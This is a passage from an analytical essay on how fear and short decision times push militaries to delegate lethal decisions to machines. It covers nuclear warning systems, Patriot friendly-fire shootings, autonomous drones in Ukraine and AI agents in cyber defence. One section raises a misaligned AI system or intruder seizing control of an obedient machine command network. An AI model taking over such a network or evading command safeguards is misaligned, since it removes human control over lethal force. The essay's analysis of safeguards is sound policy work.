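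The fear matches the prediction, but Poseidon may not involve any delegation. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish launch platforms, such as bombers, which can patrol and return, from delivery vehicles, such as missiles, which make a single trip to their target. Ballistic missiles have always steered themselves after launch. If a Russian leader decides when to send Poseidon and what it should hit, its computer only guides it to the target, as a missile's does, over a longer route. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expected it to follow a simple, fairly direct course. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target.

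Horowitz writes that Poseidon could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years, and there have been reports of a launcher on the seabed. If Russia used it this way, its designers would have to choose, as with a missile submarine, whether it needed a signal from shore to attack. If it could attack after a long silence, or after detecting nuclear explosions, Russia would have delegated the decision to a program in advance, with no crew to consider whether the radio had broken. Nothing published shows which arrangement Russia intends, and Horowitz notes that people still dispute how close the weapon is to deployment.

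Even a torpedo that leaves port only on a leader's order would take much longer than a missile to reach its target. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York, and the two governments might agree to stop fighting in that time. Moscow could not then stop the attack without a way to recall the torpedo, but a radio link for doing so would be vulnerable to hackers.

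Poseidon is thus better evidence that fear leads states to accept risky weapons than that it leads them to give machines authority. It also has an ordinary reason to be uncrewed, since a one-way nuclear weapon would kill its crew. Russia's insecurity is also partly a matter of perception, because its arsenal is far larger than Pakistan's or North Korea's. In 2026 Horowitz attributed Russian interest in uncrewed weapons to Russia's conventional inferiority to the United States, which suggests a fear of losing a war rather than of being unable to retaliate.

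Russia's reasons for concern have since grown. President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would greatly strengthen its missile defences, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). If Russia developed Poseidon because of missile defences, it should now want more weapons of this kind. If it also began letting them wait at sea with authority to attack, that would support the stronger claim about delegation.

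### Why leaders may keep the decision

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. Political leaders trust their own judgement and will not give up their most important decision. An enemy could manipulate the data an AI system receives, and there are no nuclear wars to train it on. Militaries also have less reason to want AI for nuclear weapons than for conventional war. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks and had to keep finding new ones. Nuclear planners mostly choose large targets in advance, so they have less need for AI to find them.

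Horowitz adds that leaders dislike limiting their own choices and militaries want reliable weapons. Armed forces test new systems strictly, and the difficulty of validating AI has already slowed its adoption by the American military. Even a government that feared a decapitation strike might reject automatic warning once it understood how easily an algorithm could fail. The predicted link between insecurity and automation would then be weaker, because the states that would gain most from a guaranteed response would also suffer most from a response to a false alarm.

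The argument about leaders' confidence is too strong, because confident leaders can also delegate. Eisenhower trusted his own judgement and still gave commanders authority to retaliate, because he might be dead or out of contact. British prime ministers plan for a similar situation in their letters to submarine captains. A leader can insist on deciding while alive and still arrange for someone, or something, to decide afterwards. But these leaders delegated to officers, and the Soviet military also seems to have kept people at the last step of Perimeter, which it built because it feared a strike that would destroy its leadership. The record better supports the narrower claim that leaders do not want a machine to make the final decision.

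AI could still lead governments to delegate more launch authority to officers, even if no AI system is part of nuclear command. AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which rely partly on AI, could reduce the time for a decision from about 15–30 minutes to less than 10. Horowitz similarly argues that if AI lets an enemy fight a conventional war much faster, a state may fear losing before its leaders can think, and respond by launching on warning or pre-delegating to commanders. AI that helped an enemy track mobile missiles and submarines would add to the fear, although Horowitz doubts that such tracking will soon be good enough for a disarming strike.

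### When people believe the machine

Keeping a person in charge of the launch doesn't guarantee that they will decide independently. Keating (2026) argues in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people defer too readily to automated information. Army investigators found this habit among the American crews whose Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the equipment made the alarm hard to doubt. When the Oko satellites reported American missiles, a siren sounded and a red screen flashed the words for "launch" and "missile strike". Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, later said that he "had a funny feeling in my gut" and reported a malfunction. His report would largely determine what the leadership believed. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the screen should have displayed what the satellite had actually detected, which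 was a flash. An officer who read "flash" would have to consider what caused it, instead of being told that it was a missile strike.

A warning system can be very reliable and still be wrong most of the times it sounds an alarm. Suppose that satellites detect every real attack and produce a convincing false alarm on one night in 5,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, only about 5 per cent of alarms are genuine. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 1,000, about 83 per cent are genuine. Under the thresholds calculated earlier, an alarm during the crisis would lead the exposed state to fire and the secure one to wait. The exposed state would be wrong in about one case in six, even if its officers understood the probabilities perfectly. Officers who took every alarm as genuine would also fire outside a crisis, when about 95 per cent of alarms are false.

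Petrov's case shows that a person can dismiss a machine's warning, but it gives little idea how often people do. Someone with the same doubts could reasonably have reported an attack, and an officer who had watched an AI system perform perfectly for ten years might not have doubted the warning.

In 2026 a chatbot's mistake reportedly brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported for CNN on 18 September that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations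 Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. Officials called off the operation after finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Keating writes that military aircraft were already in the air by then.

*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), in The Straits Times, quotes one of CNN's sources as calling the intelligence "entirely false" and saying that it "almost started a war". The claim about war may be exaggerated, since boarding a cargo ship need not lead to one. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not say what the ship was really carrying. US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, did not immediately comment. The Straits Times, Raw Story and Keating all draw on the CNN article, so they do not independently confirm it.

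If the account is right, nobody had given the chatbot any authority. Its error became an intelligence assessment because an analyst accepted it, and then a military plan because other people accepted the assessment. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who ran the wargames on nuclear hacking, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden uncertainty, but that with AI "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment". Human review eventually caught the mistake, which supports those who want to keep people involved. But the officials had time to check because they were dealing with a slow ship, and they would have had only minutes to check a report of incoming missiles.

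The incident also suggests that vulnerability does not explain every delegation of authority to machines. The United States was at war with Iran, but it had no reason to fear for its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Convenience and a heavy workload explain an analyst's use of a chatbot better than national vulnerability does. Fear may lead governments to automate, but individual officers can give real authority to a machine even in a very secure state.

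### Would an autocrat prefer a machine?

Automation could protect a ruler from disobedience as well as from coups. Horowitz suggests that autocrats may accept riskier uses of AI because an officer who secretly opposed the regime might refuse an order to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers predicts the opposite, because authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to delegate important decisions to people or machines. China's "Chairman Responsibility System" reserves launch authority for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party.

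Both arguments can be right about different jobs. An autocrat has good reason to automate the transmission of orders, and perhaps the delivery of weapons, because people doing those jobs could disobey, but also has good reason to keep the decision to launch. This arrangement would take authority away from officers without giving the machine any discretion, so while the ruler is alive it is closer to assertive control than to delegation. It becomes delegation only if the program can act after the ruler dies or after it loses contact with the ruler.

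Distrust of officers and fear of an enemy are hard to separate as explanations for nuclear automation, because Russia, China and North Korea are all autocracies with reason to worry about their arsenals, while the United States, Britain and France are more secure democracies. India could help distinguish the two, because it is a democracy that has long accepted a risk of decapitation. If vulnerability matters more, India should be more interested in nuclear automation than Britain. If distrust of officers matters more, India should resemble the other democracies, although its civilians also keep the armed forces at a distance.

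### Promises and safeguards

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. France and Britain have made similar statements, according to Horowitz. China's agreement counts somewhat against the prediction that the least secure states will automate most, since China accepted the principle despite worrying about a disarming strike. But AI Frontiers argues that both leaders found it easy to agree because neither would have considered handing over the decision. The agreement also leaves China free to use AI for warning, the job it worries about most, and would have allowed the Soviet satellite system that gave Petrov a false alarm.

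Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be less willing to accept a ban on automatic launch, because they may value protection against a decapitation strike more than they fear an accident. If so, the ban would mainly attract states with the least reason to automate launch. Scharre and Depp call the 2024 agreement a valuable first step and say much work remains.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, discusses Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, where AI was among the subjects. That month Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, reported on proposals by American and Chinese security experts. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists three of them: putting nuclear systems off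 limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks, and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Horowitz proposes a similar agreement on accidents with autonomous military systems, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Compliance would be hard to check because outsiders cannot tell how autonomous a system is.

Governments can also limit the damage within their own forces. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points out that soldiers can question, delay or refuse a disastrous order, whereas a fully obedient network of machines would carry it out at once. Anyone who took over the top of such a network, whether a hacker, a plotter or a misaligned AI system, would control the whole force. Torges borrows three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command:

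- *Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which cryptographic codes can authenticate.
- *Containment* limits how much of the force any one command node can reach, and avoids a software weakness that all the nodes share.
- *Soundness of command* checks the order itself, for instance by requiring a second person to approve it or by letting subordinates refuse an illegal one.

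Torges expects commanders to welcome authentication and containment, which protect their control, and to resist checks on their own orders. Fear of a decapitation strike gives them another reason to resist such checks. Suppose two officials each have an independent 80 per cent chance of surviving an attack. If both must approve a launch, the state has only a 64 per cent chance of being able to retaliate. If either can order it alone, the chance rises to 96 per cent, but either can also start a war alone. A state vulnerable to such an attack will therefore find it harder than a secure state to require a second approval.

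None of these safeguards reliably stops a lawful leader who sincerely believes a false warning. The order would be genuine, and a second official looking at the same screen would probably approve it. A fail-safe review, like the Kirkpatrick committee's in 1992, searches a whole command system for ways it could lead to unwanted use of nuclear weapons. Such a review would have to cover the information as well as the weapons. Reviewers of AI in nuclear command could feed false data into the warning system during exercises and count how often officers notice. They could also check whether officers can still see the original sensor readings and have another source of warning that does not depend on the same software.

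## Air defence and Ukrainian drones: giving weapons the decision when time or radio contact runs out

Air-defence crews have used automatic weapons in real wars since 1991, and some drones in Ukraine now attack without a pilot, whereas no automated warning system has been tested in a nuclear war. Vulnerability is also easier to observe in these cases. An air-defence crew may run out of time because a ballistic missile arrives within minutes, and a pilot may lose contact with a drone if a jammer cuts the radio link just before it reaches its target.

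### Who decides to fire a Patriot

The US Army uses the Patriot system against both aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects an object and its computer classifies it. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must then approve any launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, describes automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* as mostly all or nothing, because operators have few ways to influence an engagement once the mode is on. They can switch modes themselves, but army guidance and their commanders determine when they may.

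When the army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The designers had adapted it from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fired at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have mattered little compared with a missed warhead. Patriot works lower down, where crews have to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

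The army began to rely on automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. Hawley writes that intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and happens too fast for people to control each step. Slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile type and three to four minutes for another. Salvos leave less time for each missile. A crew that had three minutes and needed one to check each missile could check only three in a salvo of ten.

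After the 1991 war, the army came to trust automatic mode without question and reduced its crews' training and experience. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on the mode. Some 12 years later, an army investigator told him he had predicted everything that went wrong with Patriot in Iraq in 2003. Shortage of time explains why the army turned to automatic fire against ballistic missiles, but not why it prepared people so poorly to supervise it, which is better explained by the army's success in 1991.

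Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard system, has more settings, which Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None* (2018). Depending on the setting, a person controls the engagement, or the computer prepares a shot and a person approves it. In the Auto-Special setting, the ship fires by itself at any threat that fits rules the captain has approved, though the crew can still stop it.

A person's approval does not guarantee a better decision. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The captain gave the order after crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the ship's data showed it climbing. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines this case alongside the Patriot accidents.

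### The two aircraft of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's descent happened to match the computer's programmed criteria for such missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that these criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide.

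The Patriot crew, who had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.

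The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed the pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

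The crew therefore lacked communications as well as time. The inquiry listed the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning that it lacked full links to headquarters, as a contributory factor. The rules already allowed any battery to fire in self-defence, and this crew lost much of its supervision because equipment was late. Commanders don't seem to have chosen to give the crew extra freedom. American investigators also found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

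Accounts differ on whether the system fired automatically. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile, but according to the MIT slides, both of that year's shootings are believed to have happened in automatic mode. The difference may matter less than it seems, because the army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. Hawley calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

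After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to restore human control by having batteries keep their launchers on standby, which would allow a second look before any launch. But they left the system in automatic mode. In April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's own seeker picked up an American F/A-18, and the pilot was killed. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile.

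In another incident near Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile and disabled the battery without injuring anyone. An expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* said the pilot may have thought the radar was Iraqi.

According to MIT Technology Review, a Department of Defense task force still judged Patriot's performance a "substantial success", crediting the system with destroying eight or nine of Iraq's missiles. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft, so almost one in five was a mistake. The task force wrote that the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks. It also suggested that the United States had sent too many batteries because its intelligence overestimated Iraq's forces. The army had thus automated for a larger attack than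 it faced. This fits the hypothesis, because delegation depends on what the principal expects.

After the second shooting, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval for each shot. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, but Iraq fired no more of them. The army added oversight and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, though it did not lengthen training much. In Britain, a senior air force commander called for each aircraft's identification equipment to be checked after take-off and for a cockpit warning if it failed in any way.

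In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots. Fear of more accidents explains this better than a change in vulnerability does, because ballistic missiles had not become slower.

### A drone that finishes the attack

The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches its video and steers it by radio. The radio link is weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes close to any jammers protecting the target.

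Terminal guidance takes over for that last stretch. The pilot finds a target and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then looks for the same object in each new video frame and steers towards it, even if the radio fails. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), the Bumblebee drone, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can lock on to a target and strike it with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

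This delegates less than it may appear to, because a person has already chosen the target. But a pilot who has lost contact with the drone can't call off the attack if a civilian walks up to the target or the soldiers beside it surrender.

Kateryna Bondar, of the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated in a 2025 report on Ukraine's autonomous weapons that such guidance raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs about seven drones per hit without guidance and between one and two with it. These estimates are broad and do not come from a controlled comparison, and units may keep guided drones for particular targets.

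Jamming makes guidance more attractive. Suppose that pilots flying unguided drones hit 80 per cent of their targets when the radio link lasts and none when it fails, while guided drones hit 75 per cent in either case. If jammers cut one link in ten, unguided drones hit 72 per cent of their targets, and guidance adds only three percentage points. If jammers cut eight links in ten, unguided drones hit 16 per cent, and guidance adds 59 points.

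Guidance also helps an army that is short of pilots. At Bondar's rates, a pilot who flies ten drones a day would hit one or two targets without guidance and seven or eight with it. The hit rate would rise whether a commander adopted guidance because of jamming or a shortage of pilots, so a rise isn't evidence for one reason over the other.

Ukraine also uses AI against Russian drones, where time is short. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports success rates of up to 95 per cent for AI-assisted interceptor drones, but gives no rate for interceptors without AI. It also reports that interceptors account for nearly 30 per cent of aerial kills. Костенко (2026), citing the Ukrainian air force, reports in *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект* that Ukraine also uses AI in automated gun turrets.

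### A drone that chooses what to hit

With terminal guidance, the drone attacks an object that a person has looked at. A drone that chooses its own target attacks whatever its software recognises as the right kind of object, such as a military truck, in an area people selected before launch. Its developers train the software on many images of that kind of object.

The risk to civilians then depends heavily on where the weapon is used. Suppose the software recognises 90 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. On a road that only soldiers use, it would have no civilian trucks to mistake. In a town with 95 civilian trucks and five military ones, just over half of the trucks it identified as targets would be civilian.

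On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone that chose its own target killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators had programmed the drone, a cheap model called Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station and pick out an object it had learned to recognise, most likely a propane tank. It hit a wall instead and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone had failed to steer around a building.

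The evidence that no pilot was involved is fairly strong. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none in the group of about six transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside, with terrain images and code that showed which objects the drones should attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. However, the account of the software comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, and the photographed wreckage came from drones other than the one that killed the three people.

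The software missed the tanks, but people had aimed an explosive drone at a petrol station in a city. The civilian deaths were a foreseeable result of choosing that target, so they are a poor example of a machine doing something its principal would not have ordered.

Ukraine tried a broader delegation two years earlier. In 2024, according to the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten small drones flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with orders to attack whatever they found. UNITED24 Media quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Operators later sent other drones to inspect the area and found the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. The account relies on Kokhanovskyy's word, and AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the company has not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal reports a more cautious follow-up, a battery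 of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only at the last step.

### Reasons and limits in Kyiv

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, gave reasons for autonomous weapons that went well beyond jamming. razomua.media quotes him as calling them "the new nuclear weapons", which would protect the countries that have them. An aide said Fedorov believed in "the mathematics of war" and expected the drone-dominated strip along the front to empty of people. The same article reports that this strategy caused conflict within the military command. In an interview published at the end of July, Fedorov said robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible (NV, *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*).

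These remarks treat soldiers as too scarce and too valuable to leave at the front. Fedorov has another interest in the argument, because in September, after President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had dismissed him, he launched a defence-technology initiative called the Army of Robots (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*).

Ukraine's official rules are stricter than this. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. The outlet also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons. Meduza reports that Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. The ministry may allow exceptions for tests. Either way, a drone with the necessary software can choose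 a target, and only rules and settings stop a unit from letting it do so.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, doubts that human approval means much, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine. He came close to stating the hypothesis when he told UNITED24 Media, "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible." Drone makers don't expect a reversal. LB.ua interviewed Maksym Savanevskyi of the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law and took from the interview its headline that this development can no longer be stopped.

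### Did autonomy follow the jamming?

The order of events broadly supports the hypothesis. In March 2025, Bondar told Nover that people in the Ukrainian military had said they were "so far from real killer robots" (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). By January 2026, front-line units were increasingly using jam-resistant drones that could finish an attack alone, according to Charter 97's *AI Enters The Battlefield In Ukraine* (2026). Ukrainian officials say that in May 2026 Russia began testing drones over Zaporizhzhia that choose their own targets.

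Over the same period, however, the price of a suitable computer fell to a few hundred dollars, and both armies collected years of battlefield video to train software on. Cheaper technology would have encouraged autonomy even if the jamming had stayed the same. Comparing heavily jammed parts of the front with less jammed ones would better separate the effects of jamming and cheaper technology, but neither army publishes the figures.

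Jamming gives designers a reason to let a drone navigate alone, which is an old idea. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* points out that Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images of the ground with stored pictures in the 1980s. Jamming is a weaker reason to let a drone choose its own target at a petrol station, because the station doesn't move and an operator could mark the tank in a photograph before launch. The case for letting a drone choose is stronger for moving targets far behind the front, because nobody can mark them in advance and a pilot may have no link that reaches them.

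Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Zelenskyy on technology, expects jamming to force long-range weapons to become more autonomous. In an interview cited by Gwara Media (2026), he predicted that jamming would eventually make satellite navigation impossible in all of Russia, so Ukraine would need another way to guide its long-range strikes. Ukraine may already have planned for this. Two anonymous sources described a project to send 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow's airports, with software that could identify targets despite jamming. Thomas (2026), in *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports*, reports that preparations stopped in July and that a Ukrainian presidential official denied the project had existed.

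### Russia under the same jamming

Russia has responded to jamming in much the same way. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian technicians found that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but had computers powerful enough to recognise targets. The drones also carried visual markings that seem to help them fly as a group without radio. CSIS attributes the shift to autonomy to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy equipment losses.

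Most Russian systems it describes still depend on people. Software on the Lancet attack drone can refine the final approach, and one operator said that it "takes over and does the job". But Ukrainian specialists who watched video of a Lancet strike on a Ukrainian sea drone thought a person had probably steered the Lancet to the end. In the wider network, a ground station selects the target. Orion, a larger Russian drone, turned out to be conventionally piloted with limited automation, despite its maker's promises. Jamming may have made autonomy more useful, but it did not make every system autonomous, even within one army.

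Russia also had reasons unrelated to the war in Ukraine. It adopted a national AI strategy in 2019, and a presidential decree of May 2024 named AI and unmanned systems as areas where Russia should become globally competitive. A draft strategy would raise production to about 130,000 unmanned aircraft a year by 2030, though most of these would not need to choose their own targets.

The comparison counts against the idea that a threat to national survival leads a country to delegate more to autonomous weapons. Ukraine has more reason than Russia to fear losing its territory and independence, so it should have delegated more. Yet the adviser Beskrestnov said in September 2026 that Russia was ahead in AI-powered drones. He may have wanted to encourage more Ukrainian investment, and Russia may simply have more money or fewer scruples. But both armies have unreliable radio links, and this shared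 vulnerability explains their similar behaviour better than the danger to either country does.

### A cable instead of a decision

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable, so radio jammers can't block them and the pilot keeps control until impact. Russia began to use these drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. The cable limits their range, often to 10 or 20 kilometres. It can also snag or break, and its weight reduces the amount of explosive the drone can carry.

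The table compares the four ways of controlling a drone.

| | Who picks the object to hit | Effect of radio jamming | Pilot needed | Can a person call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio control | The pilot | Often ends the attack | Throughout | Yes, while the link lasts |
| Fibre-optic control | The pilot | None on the control link | Throughout | Yes, unless the cable breaks |
| Terminal guidance | The pilot | Little after lock-on | Until lock-on | Only if the link survives |
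| Own choice of target | Software, within limits set before launch | None on target selection | No | Not without a link |

Both armies bought fibre-optic drones in large numbers, which shows that commanders who lose radio contact do not always hand the decision to the weapon. Many prefer to restore contact if they can do so cheaply. American presidents made a similar choice when they paid for airborne command posts.

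But a cable doesn't address the shortage of people, because each drone still needs a pilot, and Kramer notes that pilots have become prime targets. An army that mainly feared jamming would use cables wherever they reach and keep self-targeting drones for longer distances, while one that mainly feared running out of pilots would also want self-targeting drones at the front. Ukraine's tests in Crimea, far beyond the reach of any cable, are consistent with a fear of jamming. The 2024 trial near Bakhmut took place close to the front, but before fibre-optic drones were common, so it could reflect either motive.

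### Automation without the threat

The United States has made automation central to its military plans, even though it faces neither invasion nor constant jamming. Scharre wrote in a preface to Hawley's paper that automation was a core part of a strategy to restore American technological dominance. Keating reports that in the autumn of 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI.

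The wish to stay dominant could count as fear of losing a competitive position, but then the hypothesis would fit almost any army that buys new weapons. The hypothesis is easier to test if vulnerability means a particular loss the principal expects, such as a cut radio link or a missile strike in four minutes.

In that narrower sense, the American war with Iran in 2026 is a case of automation for advantage. Keating writes that an AI-based system called Maven helped American forces strike 1,000 targets on the first day. One of the strikes hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children, probably because the system held outdated data. American commanders chose the pace of that attack, unlike a Patriot crew that has a minute to decide.

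Israel's war in Gaza raises the same problem. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas members to bomb, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. If the report is right, the demand for more targets was enough to give the software much of the real authority, even though jamming had not cut the soldiers off from their commanders and Hamas could not have overrun Israel.

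## Cyber defence: whether rising attacks lead defenders to let AI agents act alone

Unlike a Patriot crew in automatic mode, which knows roughly how long a missile takes to arrive, network defenders seldom know how long they have, because an intruder may already be inside when the first alert appears. If they have to wake a manager before disconnecting a server, the intruder keeps working while they wait. Hackers' use of AI grew sharply in autumn 2026, which offers a chance to see whether a growing threat led defenders to let software act without human approval.

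### What a defender can hand over

An AI agent here is a program built on a language model that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. The table lists five actions a defender might let an agent take, starting with the easiest to undo.

| Action | How to undo it | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Block traffic from an address | Delete the rule | Turn away customers or partners |
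| Revoke an account or password | Issue a new one | Lock out an employee, or stop every program that uses the account |
| Isolate a machine | Reconnect it | Halt whatever depends on the machine |
| Install a fix | Remove it, if possible, and repair what it broke | Bring down a working system |
| Strike back at the attacking computer | Often impossible | Damage a bystander's computer or provoke another state |

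The order is only a rough guide to risk. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to judge an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality and predictability as well as its reversibility. An administrator can reconnect a hospital server in a minute, for example, but a patient may already have been harmed if a doctor needed the records while the server was offline.

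As with nuclear weapons, permission to act differs from the ability to act. An agent that runs with an administrator's password can do the first four things on the list even if company policy allows it only the first. An intruder who takes control of the agent can do the same. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends replacing permanent machine passwords with short-lived ones that cover a single task. Like a coded lock on a warhead, such a password limits what the agent can do, regardless of its instructions.

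### Faster attacks and more of them

The FBI published that notice on 5 December 2026. It describes AI-run attacks as significantly faster than human ones and urges organisations to revoke stolen passwords and isolate affected machines automatically, and have staff review the result afterwards. But it gives no measured times for intrusions or human responses, and there seems to be no public comparison of the two for 2026.

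The nearest thing to a figure comes from the NCSC, which said in July that attackers using AI could already cut the time needed to study a target and find its weaknesses from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. That work mostly happens before a break-in, so speeding it up gives defenders less time to fix weaknesses, but not necessarily less time to stop an intruder who is already inside. The figure therefore supports automating fixes more than automating isolation.

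More attacks can overwhelm analysts even if no single attack is faster. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to check an alert and approve a response. The analyst can keep up with five alerts an hour, but at twelve the backlog grows by six every hour, and after four hours a new alert waits another four hours for review. A company in that position can hire more analysts, ignore some alerts or let software handle them. Fear of attack and a shortage of staff would then lead to the same decision, as with Ukraine's drone pilots.

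### Nuclear and cyber pre-delegation compared

Feaver and Geers asked in 2017 whether the reasons for giving nuclear commanders advance authority also applied to officers who defend computer networks. They found three similarities:

- Both kinds of attack can be very fast. A cyberattack may do its damage before a commander has collected any evidence, so they thought some defences would need automatic responses rather than an officer with standing permission.
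- Both can come as a surprise. Antivirus companies were collecting more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day, which made it hard to list the emergencies in advance, as Eisenhower's instructions had. Cyber authority might therefore have to be looser, and go further down the ranks.
- Both involve technology that few political leaders understand well enough to direct in a crisis.

The argument for delegating authority in case contact with leaders is lost applies less well to cyber defence, because leaders are alive and reachable during most cyberattacks. A hacker might cut leaders off from their forces, as in the wargame with 580 players, but ordinary network defenders mainly fear running out of time. Feaver and Geers thought modern communications might reduce the need to pre-delegate.

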